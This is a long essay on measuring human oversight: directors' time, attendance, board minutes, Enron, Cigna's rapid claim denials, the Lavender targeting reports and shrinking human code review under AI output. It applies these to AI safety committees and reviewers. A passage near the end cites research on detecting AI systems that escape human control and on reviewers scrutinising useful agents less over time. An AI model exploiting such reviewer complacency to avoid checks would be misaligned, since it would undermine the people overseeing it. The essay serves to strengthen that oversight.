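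Both designs have weaknesses. A merger that frees a director from a commitment may also take away useful business contacts. Ljungqvist and Raff (2017) object in *Busy Directors* that a death also makes the board smaller until it finds a replacement, so the effect of lost attention is hard to separate from the effect of the vacancy.

A study of directors who gave up one of their board seats provides further evidence (University at Buffalo, 2020). Shares in the companies where they stayed did better than expected over the next three days, especially if the director had specialised expertise or the company was small or in a risky sector such as technology. The directors became more involved at these companies and did not look for new seats.

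Together these studies make it quite likely that directors monitor less well when their time is reduced. They do not show that a company would do better by replacing a busy director. A very able director with four board seats may do a worse job than they would with two, but still a better one than the available replacement.

### When experience on one board helps on another

Ljungqvist and Raff asked when a demanding seat on another board might be an advantage. Forty-three American brokerage firms closed their research departments between 2000 and 2008, and many companies lost analysts who covered them. The closures stemmed from the economics of the research business, not the companies' prospects. Directors of the affected companies responded by attending more meetings, presumably because they could no longer rely on the analysts to spot problems. Ljungqvist and Raff then looked at these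 directors' other boards.

The answer depended on how much the two companies had in common. The study treated companies as related if the profits of one helped to predict the profits of the other, beyond what market and industry trends could explain. Directors became 0.65 percentage points more likely to attend at least three quarters of their meetings at the other company if the two were related, and 0.86 points less likely if they were not. It seems that what directors learned at one company made their work at a related company more useful, while unrelated companies only competed for their time.

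These are small changes in attendance, which is a crude measure of effort. But they suggest that the subject of a person's other commitments matters as well as the number. A member of an AI safety committee who also oversees a cybersecurity company may notice weaknesses that a colleague from a food company would miss. In the United States, however, an AI developer cannot fill its board with directors of rival developers, because the Clayton Act, as Ljungqvist and Raff mention, bars the same person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.

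They also found that when a distracted director did less, the others on the same board usually did less too. This may be because people are less embarrassed to do little when a colleague does the same, or because some tasks, such as investigating possible fraud, are less worthwhile without colleagues' help. On boards in a crisis, however, the other directors did more to make up for the missing effort. In ordinary times, one overstretched member may therefore weaken a committee by more than the loss of their own work.

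### More duties, the same number of meetings

A director with only one seat can also be overloaded if that board has too much to do. Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026), in *Board Overload*, document how American regulators, courts and investors have added to boards' duties over the past two decades. Boards must now deal with subjects such as money laundering, data security and climate risk, as well as older ones such as executive pay and choosing the next chief executive. Generative AI has added to these duties, and some investors have said they will vote against directors whose companies do not oversee it adequately.

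Boards have not grown or met more often to cope with this. Large American companies have averaged just under 11 directors for decades. Their boards met an average of 7.7 times in 2024, down slightly from about eight times a year two decades earlier.

Shapira and colleagues found that committees did not meet more often either, although practitioners often say that the additional work happens there. For example, Amazon's nominating committee still met four times a year after the company made it responsible for environmental and social issues in 2018. Some directors said in interviews with the researchers that they now do more between formal meetings, in calls, dinners and private conversations with managers. Published meeting counts leave out this work, so boards' capacity may have grown somewhat more than those counts show.

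Shapira and colleagues distinguish two effects of overload on boards. First, individual directors may receive hundreds of pages before a meeting on subjects they do not know well. Even hard-working people then start to rely on mental shortcuts and lose the motivation to learn about unfamiliar issues. Second, even if all members have read everything, the board can discuss only so much in one meeting, and it is reluctant to drop matters that the law requires it to cover. They consider this lack of shared time the more serious constraint today, and counting how many other boards a director sits on does not measure it.

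The kind of work matters as well. Gai and Cheng's *The Effect of Board Leadership Roles and Committee Responsibilities on Governance Effectiveness* uses data on what directors did on more than 3,000 American boards between 1999 and 2023. Governance tended to be weaker where directors held more leadership roles, such as chairing the board, or served on the same type of committee at several companies. It tended to be stronger where directors served on a more varied mix of committees.

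In *Are Corporate Board Members Too Busy to Do Their Jobs Well?* (Journal of Management Studies), Gai and Cheng suggest that varied work helps directors divide their attention, and advise against making a director the audit expert on every board they sit on. This is somewhat surprising given Ljungqvist and Raff's finding that serving related companies makes a director more attentive. Both can be true, since a director could do different jobs at companies in related industries. But Gai and Cheng's explanation is tentative, because companies choose who sits on which committee, and those that offer directors varied work may be better run in other ways.

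### Hours per item on an AI review committee

For an AI review committee, the most useful measure of capacity is probably the number of hours each member has for each decision. Suppose an AI developer's board has a safety committee of five outside directors. Each year it decides on four major model releases and 16 smaller matters, such as changes to a safeguard. Assume that:

- each member gives the company 228 hours a year, the 2011 average for a directorship
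- 148 of these hours go to the rest of the board's work and to routine reports, which leaves 80 for the committee's decisions
- each smaller matter takes two hours, or 32 hours in total
- the file on a major release has 400 pages, and members read technical material at 20 pages an hour
- the committee spends two hours discussing each release.

The 228 hours come from data, and the other figures are invented for illustration. After the smaller matters, each member has 48 hours left for four releases, or 12 hours per release. Discussion takes two of those hours, and in the other ten a member can read 200 pages, half of the file. The table shows what happens if one assumption changes.

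| Change | Hours per release | Hours left for reading | Share of the file read |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 50% |
| A member has 60 hours for decisions instead of 80 | 7 | 5 | 25% |
| The developer releases eight models instead of four | 6 | 4 | 20% |
| The file has 800 pages instead of 400 | 12 | 10 | 25% |

A member who loses a quarter of their hours, perhaps because of a new seat elsewhere, reads only half as much as before. The smaller matters and the discussions take as long as ever, so the whole loss comes out of reading time. Doubling the number of releases does even more damage, and a limit on outside seats would not solve that problem because nobody on the committee has taken on another commitment.

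The committee can cope better if its members divide the file. Together they have 50 hours to read each release, and reading the whole file once takes 20, so they have enough time for two members to read each page. They could also ask the company's staff for a summary, but the people who write it would then decide which problems the committee sees.

An annual average can overstate the time members have to review a file. If a release file arrives on a Monday and the vote is on Friday, a member with a full-time job may not find ten hours that week, however quiet the rest of the year is. Anyone doing this calculation for a real committee should also ask how long before the vote members receive the file.

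For a case reviewer, dividing the length of the shift by the number of items is enough to show how much time each item can get. A reviewer with six hours and 720 items has 30 seconds for each. If a proper check requires opening a second document and takes two minutes, the reviewer can properly check at most a quarter of the items. Even a very conscientious reviewer will have to let the rest through on trust or after a quick glance.

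Calculations like these can prove that an overseer did not examine everything. If they show that the overseer had ample time, that is only weak evidence of scrutiny, because the overseer may not have used it.

### Limits on the number of seats

Many companies and investors have rules on how many board seats a director may hold. Ljungqvist and Raff report that 74% of S&P 500 companies restricted their directors' other seats in 2016, up from 27% in 2006. Some set a maximum, while others required the chair's permission.

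The limits have always varied. According to Ferris and colleagues, the Council of Institutional Investors recommended in 1998 that directors with full-time jobs should normally sit on no more than two other boards. The National Association of Corporate Directors had suggested three or four, and the Business Roundtable opposed limits altogether. Institutional Shareholder Services is a proxy adviser, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote. When Stein and Zhao wrote in 2019, it recommended voting against chief executives who sat on more than two outside boards, but accepted up to six for other directors. It had proposed reducing these limits to one and four.

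It makes sense to treat chief executives more strictly, given Stein and Zhao's results, because a demanding job can take up at least as much time as another board seat. The exact numbers have less support. Fich and Shivdasani admit that their threshold of three boards was somewhat arbitrary, and they chose it partly because it split the directors in their sample roughly in half. They did not recommend a general limit, partly because the prospect of more seats gives directors a reason to do their work well.

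A count of board seats also leaves out many commitments. Fich and Shivdasani did not count the boards of private companies, charities or other non-profits, and Ferris and colleagues counted only seats at companies in their own sample. These omissions matter more for AI oversight than for the average industrial company. A member of an AI safety committee may be a professor who also runs a laboratory, advises a government and has founded a start-up, but would still be counted as a director with one seat.

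A high number of board seats is a good reason to ask a director where the hours will come from, especially if the director also has a full-time job or has just accepted another seat. It is not enough to conclude that the director fails to read the papers, because the effects in the studies are averages and mostly small. A low number is even less informative. To judge whether someone has time for an AI safety committee, an investor would need a list of all their paid and unpaid work, and the number and length of the files the committee has to decide on.

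## Attendance and time spent

An overseer with plenty of free time may not spend it on oversight. Meeting attendance and the time spent on each decision are better evidence of what overseers did. Attendance is mainly useful for judging review bodies, which meet a few times a year. Decision times are more useful for judging case reviewers, because their software often logs when they open and close an item.

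A committee member who misses a meeting cannot question the presenters or hear their answers, and usually cannot vote. The member may have read the file and sent comments, but absence is still fairly good evidence that they did not scrutinise what the committee decided that day. Attendance is much harder to interpret as evidence of scrutiny.

### The 75% rule

*§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to state how many board meetings they held in the last financial year. Each company must also name every current director who attended fewer than 75% of the meetings they should have attended, counting board meetings and the director's committee meetings together. It does not have to publish other directors' attendance.

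If shareholders are told only whether a director attended at least 75% of meetings, they cannot tell a director who attended every meeting from one who missed a quarter of them, or a director who attended 74% from one who never came.

Adding board and committee meetings together can also conceal long absences from the board. Suppose a board meets eight times a year and one director's committees meet twelve times. That director can miss five board meetings, attend everything else and reach exactly 75%, so the company does not have to name them.

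Attendance figures omit some decisions. Boards can act by written consent, where the directors sign a resolution without meeting. According to a 2007 interpretation reproduced in PwC's *Section 233 Item 407* (2007), such decisions do not count as meetings for the attendance rule. If an AI developer's board approved a model release this way, its attendance record would stay the same even if the directors never discussed the release.

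An annual percentage also gives every meeting the same weight. A safety committee member who attends eleven of twelve meetings has an excellent record, even if the committee made its decision about the year's most dangerous model at the meeting they missed. Anyone assessing the committee should ask who was present when it made its main decisions.

### Paying directors to attend

Many companies pay their outside directors a fee for each board meeting they attend. Adams and Ferreira (2008), in *Do directors perform for pay?*, studied listed companies from 1996 to 2003, where the fee averaged roughly $1,000. Directors were less likely to have attendance problems where the fee was higher. This surprised the researchers, because $1,000 is a small sum for most such directors.

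In *Regulatory Pressure and Bank Directors' Incentives to Attend Board Meetings*, Adams and Ferreira (2008) studied 35 large American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) from 1986 to 1999, using 5,707 yearly observations of directors. Bank directors ought to have excellent attendance records, because regulators' handbooks tell them to attend, examiners may criticise individuals who don't, and courts have held them to a stricter standard of care than other directors.

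The bank companies named directors for poor attendance in 9.4% of cases, compared with about 3% in the researchers' sample of mostly non-financial companies. Bank boards are larger, which may make each member feel less needed, but the gap remained after correcting for board size. These figures cover only the severe cases. Two of the companies published fuller records, which show that in an average year 35.7% of directors at one and 25.5% at the other missed board meetings.

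Here too, an extra $1,000 in fees per meeting was associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the probability that a company named a director, which is roughly half the average rate.

The causation may run the other way. Directors have some say over their own pay, so a board whose members expect to attend anyway might choose to be paid in meeting fees. To test this, Adams and Ferreira related first-year directors' attendance to the fee the company had paid two years earlier, before they joined. These directors could not have influenced that fee, yet the effect was at least as large. The test used only about a tenth of the data, so its result is only suggestive.

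The number of other boards a director sat on had no statistically reliable effect on attendance in this sample, but sudden distractions did in later studies.

Adams and Ferreira also expected directors with poor attendance records to be more likely to leave the board, either because the regulator had embarrassed them or because their colleagues had asked them to go. About 12% of directors had been named more than twice during their time at the bank, but past attendance problems did not predict who left, which suggests that the banks did not replace directors for being absent. Age, retirement and board size did predict departures.

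If a sum that is trivial to a wealthy director can halve the rate of serious absence, attendance is a poor measure of how much that director cares about the company's affairs. The fee gets directors to attend, but neither study looked at what they did in meetings. Bank regulators have long known that attendance is not enough. Adams and Ferreira cite a 1988 review of 171 failed national banks by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. It found that 60% had boards that lacked banking knowledge or were uninformed or passive in their supervision. The review would be more informative if it had also covered banks that survived, since many of their boards may have been no better.

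### Why boards in trouble meet more often

Like attendance, the number of meetings a board holds is a misleading measure of effort, but for a different reason. *The Changing Nature of Corporate Board Activity* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2015) cites a 1999 finding by Vafeas that boards meet more often after a company has performed poorly. A simple comparison between companies will therefore tend to find that those with the most board meetings are doing badly, but this does not show that the meetings harmed them.

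Adams and colleagues found the same pattern in data on 1,500 to 5,000 American companies a year from 1996 to 2010. It also held for individual directors who sat on several boards, who attended more meetings at whichever company was doing relatively badly.

Company troubles can make a board meet more often, so Adams and colleagues needed to separate their effect from that of the meetings themselves. They used directors' experience at other companies, because a board whose members had attended many meetings elsewhere would probably meet more often too. More activity was still associated with lower company valuations, mainly where committees did a large share of the work and outside directors had less contact with the company's executives.

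This was a very preliminary draft, and its method has a weakness, because companies that expect trouble may recruit directors with a history of busy boards. The result is still a reason not to treat frequent meetings as a sign of better oversight. It fits Shapira and colleagues' findings on board overload, although they reported that large companies' boards and committees had not met more often over the past two decades. The increase that Adams and colleagues measured followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, so most of it probably came before the period Shapira and colleagues describe.

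An AI developer's safety committee may meet every week because it is unusually diligent or because the company recently had a serious incident. To tell which, an outsider would need to know whether the weekly meetings were already scheduled before the incident.

### What Enron's board missed

Enron was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, drew on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of documents. It made six findings against the board, none of which concerned poor attendance.

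The board appeared capable and followed a normal routine. In 2001 it had 15 members, including a former accounting professor who chaired the audit committee. It usually met five times a year, with special meetings by telephone as needed. Regular meetings took two days, one for committees and one for the full board, and each session generally lasted one to two hours. The company scheduled committee sessions so that directors could attend every committee they served on. Directors said they spent between two hours and two days preparing.

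Much of what went wrong involved a series of private investment funds called LJM. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and ran the funds, which bought assets from Enron. He could therefore profit from the buyer's side of deals in which he was supposed to protect the seller. Enron's code of conduct prohibited this, but the board approved an exception three times. The table shows how long directors spent on some of the relevant matters.

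| Meeting | Time | What the directors had in front of them |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee, February 1999 | About 90 minutes for the whole meeting | One page from the auditor, Andersen, rating several of Enron's accounting issues as high-risk |
| Full board, June 1999 | One hour by telephone, shared with five other matters | The proposal for the first LJM fund, faxed three days earlier |
| Finance committee, October 1999 | 90 minutes for the whole meeting | The proposal for the second fund |
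| Audit committee, February 2000 | 15 to 30 minutes on LJM | One page listing eight deals |
| Audit committee, February 2001 | 15 to 30 minutes on LJM | Two pages listing twelve deals |

Every member of Enron's audit committee attended its February 1999 meeting. According to a lawyer for one of the auditors present, the auditors described some of the company's practices as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". Nobody objected or asked for a second opinion. The committee's chairman later testified that he did not recall hearing that the practices pushed limits.

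During the hour-long call in June 1999, the directors also dealt with a stock split, the employee share plan, a new company jet, a power plant in the Middle East and a reorganisation. If they had divided the time equally, the first LJM fund would have received ten minutes.

At the two annual reviews, the audit committee spent between one and four minutes per deal. Short discussions do not prove neglect, since members might have studied the deals at home, but the subcommittee had better evidence of it. Enron was supposed to prepare approval sheets for each deal, typically only a few pages long, and the committee's members admitted they had never asked for one. The second list also included an entry for "Raptors I, II, III, IV", a set of complicated transactions meant to protect Enron from losses on its investments. The directors later insisted they had known of only three Raptors, but a member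 who read that line carefully could have asked about the fourth.

The board also failed to find out what Fastow was earning. In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of his income from the funds. The chairman of the compensation committee twice asked a company officer for figures on senior executives' outside income, did not get them, and did not pursue the matter. A year later, after newspapers had reported on the funds, Fastow admitted to two directors that he had made $45 million.

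The directors rejected the criticism, saying they had worked hard, asked probing questions, and relied on assurances from managers, the auditor and the company's law firm. One said that being a director was a part-time job and that nobody could blame the board for problems others had concealed from it. The subcommittee agreed that managers had misled the board about some things, such as how many employees had a stake in the funds. But it did not accept this as a general excuse, because the board had known about and approved both the conflict of interest and the risky accounting.

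Investigators looked at Enron's board because the company collapsed, and many boards of healthy companies may have spent just as little time on similar matters, so the case does not prove that short meetings lead to disaster. But it does show that a well-qualified committee with every member present can hear a serious warning and do nothing. Counting meetings can also mislead. Enron's board met almost daily at times between October 2001 and the bankruptcy, so a count would have made 2001 look like its most diligent year.

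### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

For case reviewers, the nearest equivalent to a meeting's length is the average time per item. The most extreme published figure comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and its partner The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compares the test or treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If they do not match, the software marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial.

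Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

One of the doctors rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if this doctor had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, that would have left less than ten seconds per claim. Nobody could have read these patients' files in that time, even if the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

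ProPublica also described a case in which Cigna refused a patient's claim for a $350 vitamin D test as not medically necessary, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, partly because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. One reversal does not show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and appeals would not show this either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

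Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payments to doctors for common, relatively low-cost procedures. On a fact page about the process, Cigna added that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, that the resulting denials are less than 1% of all its claims, and that the software only matches codes and does not use AI. It also said the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it.

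These answers make the process look less harmful, but they hardly address what the doctors did. If software pays the 94% automatically, the doctors handle only the rest, and the 1.2 seconds refers to those denials. Whether the software counts as AI also matters little here, because a person who approves its output without looking provides no check on it.

Patients have sued Cigna over PxDx in California and Connecticut. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty to proceed, noting that Cigna's own rules required a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). He dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let the plaintiffs revise them (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*,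 2025).

The 2025 ruling decided only whether the complaint was good enough to continue, so it did not settle whether the reviews were adequate. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. That month, the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026).

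### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation into Lavender. Israeli intelligence officers told them that the system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers' superiors reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

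The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine independently whether each target was legitimate under international law and the military's own directives.

The 20-second figure is one officer's recollection, not a logged average like Cigna's, so it deserves less weight. His account of what he did with the time is more useful. Twenty seconds may be enough to tell whether a voice on a recording is a man's, but a male civilian whom the system had confused with a militant of the same name would still pass that check. If the officer's account is right, he did examine something, and his check could have stopped a strike, but only for one kind of error. The military's version is that other analysts did the real checking earlier. If so,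 it would make more sense to measure their time.

### What decision times can prove

Both cases use the same reasoning as the earlier calculation of hours per item. A reviewer who took less time than a proper check requires did not do one. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer did, since they may have been answering email with the file open.

Suppose a Cigna doctor needs two minutes to open a patient's file and find the relevant entry. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, so they could have checked at most 1% of the claims properly, even if they spent no time on the rest.

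This limit is reliable only if both numbers in it are accurate. Someone has to decide what a proper check includes, and employers will be tempted to define it to fit the time available. The log also has to capture all the work, including work done earlier or elsewhere. A committee member who reads a file at home and votes in thirty seconds has done nothing wrong, and a reviewer may have seen the same case the day before.

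Experts, such as a radiologist who recognises a fracture in two seconds, could object that such minimum times are insulting. An employer that sets the minimum by watching beginners will accuse its best people of negligence. It may also teach them to leave finished items open until the minimum time has passed.

This is a good argument against copying a minimum time from one job or person to another. It is a much weaker defence of the review times in the Cigna case, because even a doctor with thirty years of practice cannot judge a medical record without opening it. It therefore makes sense to base the minimum on how long a fast expert takes to open and scan the necessary documents, with no allowance for thinking. This minimum will be low enough that few careful reviewers fall below it, but it will miss many careless ones.

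How a reviewer's times vary may be more informative than their average. Someone who reads what they approve will usually take longer over a complicated item than a simple one, and longer still over an item with something odd in it. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on every item, whether it is one line or forty pages, probably isn't reading the long ones.

Review times can also change over months. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, concludes from a literature review and 14 expert interviews that people review an AI agent's outputs less critically as the agent proves useful. The study did not measure review times, but the claim would be easy to test by comparing a reviewer's logged times from their first and twelfth months.

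### When reviewers have twice as much to review

If careful review prevents errors, errors should increase when reviewers have less time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company where this should have happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that someone has accepted into the product). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

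The engineers reached the target after ten months. By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, partly because it had more developers. Only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company coped mainly by having AI tools review the code (approximate shares are below).

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
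|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | 50% | 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review and to have handled almost all the additional work by clicking "approve". A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since some changes are fine as they are. But it would be a strange coincidence if the number of changes that needed a comment had stayed within what reviewers could manage.

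Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence that halving attention does not simply double errors. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or human review at this company may never have prevented many reversals, perhaps because its main benefit was helping colleagues learn about each other's code.

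The evidence has limits, several of which He and colleagues point out. Reversals are a crude measure that misses hidden defects, security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, although total output grew faster. The company may also have used AI mainly for safer changes. Nobody timed the reviewers. Their doubled load makes it reasonable to infer that each change got less attention, but they may have made some time by giving up other work.

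For overseers of AI systems, the most important gap in the reversal rate is that it can miss rare, serious faults. A developer who notices a broken button reverses the change the same afternoon, but a security hole may go unnoticed for years. If a reviewer stopped looking for such holes, the reversal rate would not change for a long time. He and colleagues' results therefore suggest that a company can reduce human review without visible damage in the short run, but they don't show that the review was unnecessary.

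Public code shows a similar decline in human review, but the pattern is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code review in more than 2,000 open-source repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and this share stayed roughly constant. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for most of it.

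Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. But their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so some of them were already working with little review.

### Waiting time is not reading time

Studies of code review often report how long a change stayed open, because that is easy to calculate from public records. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source changes made by a person together with an AI tool closed faster than those made by either alone, and that most of them closed without any explicit review. Changes from contributors with little or no previous involvement in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, even though newcomers know the code less well.

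He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes by the same developer in the same month. The AI-written changes also received slightly more comments, which He and colleagues took as a sign that reviewers engaged with them more. But if an overloaded reviewer opens a change, leaves it for two days and then approves it in ten seconds, the recorded time is still two days. So when the workload rises, items can stay open longer even as reviewers spend less time reading them.

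A more useful log would record which documents the reviewer opened for each item and how long each was in the active window. An eye tracker could also show whether the reviewer looked at the relevant passage, though not whether they understood it. For most purposes, the list of documents would probably be enough. If Cigna's spreadsheet had included a column for the number of patient files opened, zeros in that column would have settled the dispute about whether its doctors examined those claims.

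## Questions asked and the written record

A release committee member who reads a file closely often finds something missing, such as the test results behind a summary. Asking for those results counts as inquiry, which means seeking information nobody has offered. Asking a presenter to repeat a figure doesn't count, because the figure has already been given. A case reviewer inquires by opening a document the software did not display or by phoning the applicant.

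Asking questions is better evidence of scrutiny than attending meetings. Anyone can attend without opening the file, but it is hard to ask for a missing document without knowing roughly what the file contains. If the request comes before the vote, an unfavorable answer can also change the decision. Enron's audit committee never asked for the approval sheets on the deals it reviewed.

Questions are still only an indicator of genuine scrutiny. A member may ask one that a colleague or an AI system drafted, then vote as they had already intended. Another may ask nothing because the file contains everything they need to know. Judging overseers by their questions over many decisions is therefore safer, but it requires a record. For review bodies, that record is the minutes, which outsiders seldom see.

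### The minutes of eleven Israeli companies

In *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) analysed a year of minutes from each of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes recorded what each participant said, according to an earlier and longer version of the paper (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011). They ran to 4,758 pages and covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, mostly in 2008.

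Schwartz-Ziv divided the minutes into 2,459 issues and assigned each to one of 23 topics, such as audit, the budget or a business project. She noted whether the board had only received an update or had made a decision, and whether it had asked for further information. For decisions, she also noted how many options the board had, whether the vote was unanimous, and whether the result followed the chief executive's proposal fully, partly or not at all.

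She also recorded initiatives, in which the board changed or added something itself. A minor initiative was a small change to a proposal, such as approving a lease with a few revisions. In a major one, the board helped define what the company should do. For example, one board had to approve a policy on which employees received company cars. A director persuaded the others to examine it, and over two meetings they compared it with other companies' policies and wrote a new one.

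The table gives the main results. Except in the last two rows, the figures are averages in which each company counts equally.

| What the minutes showed | Share |
|---|---|
| Board had only one option before it | 99% of decisions |
| Board did not fully follow the chief executive's proposal | 2.5% of decisions |
| Vote was not unanimous | 3.3% of decisions |
| Board asked for further information or an update | 8% of issues |
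| Board took an initiative | 8.1% of issues |
| Board asked, took an initiative or departed from the chief executive's proposal | 19.2% of issues |
| The same, at least once in the meeting | 63% of meetings |

The rate of disagreement with the chief executive was 2.5%, as the 2013 abstract states. Some summaries, including the abstract of the 2011 version, give 3.3%, but the tables in that version show that 3.3% was the share of votes on which directors disagreed with one another.

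One person did all the coding, and Schwartz-Ziv reviewed it at least twice. Without a second coder, nobody can tell how often another reader would have classified an issue differently. This matters most for the initiatives, because deciding whether a board "slightly" modified a proposal takes judgement.

### Passive boards or active monitors

These figures could describe boards that do very little. Managers chose what to propose, offered no alternative, and got what they wanted about 39 times out of 40. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive kept the board informed of the negotiations, made the choice alone and then announced it. The directors' only decision was to approve the legal papers two meetings later. Another board had a choice between two sets of accounting assumptions with very different effects on the company's results. It refused to choose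 for several months and told the parties to agree among themselves.

The boards probably made decisions more often than they received updates, although *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a summary by NBER, the American research organisation that published the working paper, emphasises the opposite. The working paper gives 1,422 decisions and 1,037 updates in one place, and the reverse in another. It also gives the number of issues in each broad category and the share that ended in a decision. Multiplying these and adding up the results gives about 1,430 decisions, which is close to the first count.

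Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that the boards were "active monitors", mainly because they did something active in 63% of meetings. But a meeting covered about six issues on average, and one request for an update on a minor matter made the whole meeting count as active. The share of issues on which boards were active, 19.2%, is a better guide to how often directors did more than listen and approve.

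The 8% for requests probably understates how inquisitive the boards were, because many of the issues gave directors nothing to ask about. In 191 cases, the board was only approving the minutes of an earlier meeting. When all issues are counted together instead of averaged by company, boards asked for more information on 11% of them, or about 13% without the 361 formal matters. The share was 26% for audit matters and 17% for budgets. Directors asked most where a monitor would be expected to, which is some evidence that they were not asking at random.

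The chief executives of two companies in the study sought approval for similar plans, each offering early retirement to many employees at great expense, and their boards handled the requests very differently. At the first company, a director asked how much new employees would cost compared with current ones. The chief executive said they would cost less and gave a single total for the plan, without explaining the assumptions behind it. The board approved the plan almost at once, although the chief executive relied on an earlier discussion held before many of the directors had joined.

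Although the second board received a detailed breakdown of direct and indirect costs, it also asked which criteria would determine who could retire early and in which professions the company would hire replacements. It got the answers at the next meeting, discussed them and only then approved the plan.

Both boards asked about costs and approved unanimously, so counting votes or questions would not show how they differed. The first board accepted an answer it could not check, while the second withheld its approval until it had what it needed. Even so, the second board might have approved the plan whatever the criteria were.

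Choosing between the passive and active readings requires knowing how good the proposals were. Boards have little to object to if managers bring only sound plans, perhaps because they expect hard questions. A researcher could have independent experts rate the proposals without knowing the outcome, then check whether boards asked more about the weak ones and whether the answers led to changes. If boards asked as often about good proposals as bad ones, their questions would look like a habit.

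Another useful test would be to check whether overseers received the information they requested and, if not, whether they asked again. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not do this, because managers often sent the information outside the meeting. A board's request for a report counts towards the 8% even if the board never receives the report, never mentions it again and so learns nothing from it.

The differences between the companies may be more useful than the averages. Boards asked for information on anywhere from 1% to 21% of issues. But with only eleven companies, it would be difficult to find out whether the board that asked most often prevented more mistakes.

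Directors also asked much more in committees. After allowing for differences in who attended, the odds of a request at a full board meeting were less than a third of those at a committee meeting. Anyone who read only the full board's minutes would miss much of the questioning. Directors with more executive experience asked more often, while meetings with a higher share of outside directors had fewer requests and fewer initiatives. Perhaps the insiders, who on these boards could include ministry officials and employees' representatives, knew better what to ask for. This is a correlation in a small sample, but it is a reason not to assume that independent members will ask the most questions.

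The companies were also unusual. Ministers appointed the directors, who received only $185 to $350 per meeting, and in practice reappointment did not depend on how well the directors or the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with stronger financial incentives to be more active. They also note that earlier interviews with directors of large American companies found a similar reluctance to confront the chief executive.

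### When boards stop asking

Tuggle, Sirmon and colleagues (2010), in *Commanding Board of Director Attention*, used records of American companies' board meetings to measure how much of the discussion went to monitoring. Boards gave monitoring more attention when the company was doing worse than before and less when it was doing better. This pattern depended on whether the chief executive chaired the board.

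Asking fewer questions when a company's financial results are good may be a sensible use of limited time, since poor results are a reason to look more closely. It is riskier when the results don't reflect the danger. An AI developer's revenue may grow fastest just after it releases a much more capable model, which is also when its safety committee has the most to ask about. If the committee asks fewer questions as sales rise, even though the files are getting longer and the models more capable, it is probably basing its scrutiny on sales.

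The finding also means that many questions in a year's minutes may only reflect a bad year. An outsider would learn more from what the committee asked when everything seemed to be going well.

### Blue Bell's missing discussions

American judges have had to decide what to conclude when minutes show no sign of scrutiny. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, so contamination was the most obvious danger to its customers and its business. In 2015, an outbreak of listeria bacteria in its ice cream killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed its factories for months and needed rescue financing.

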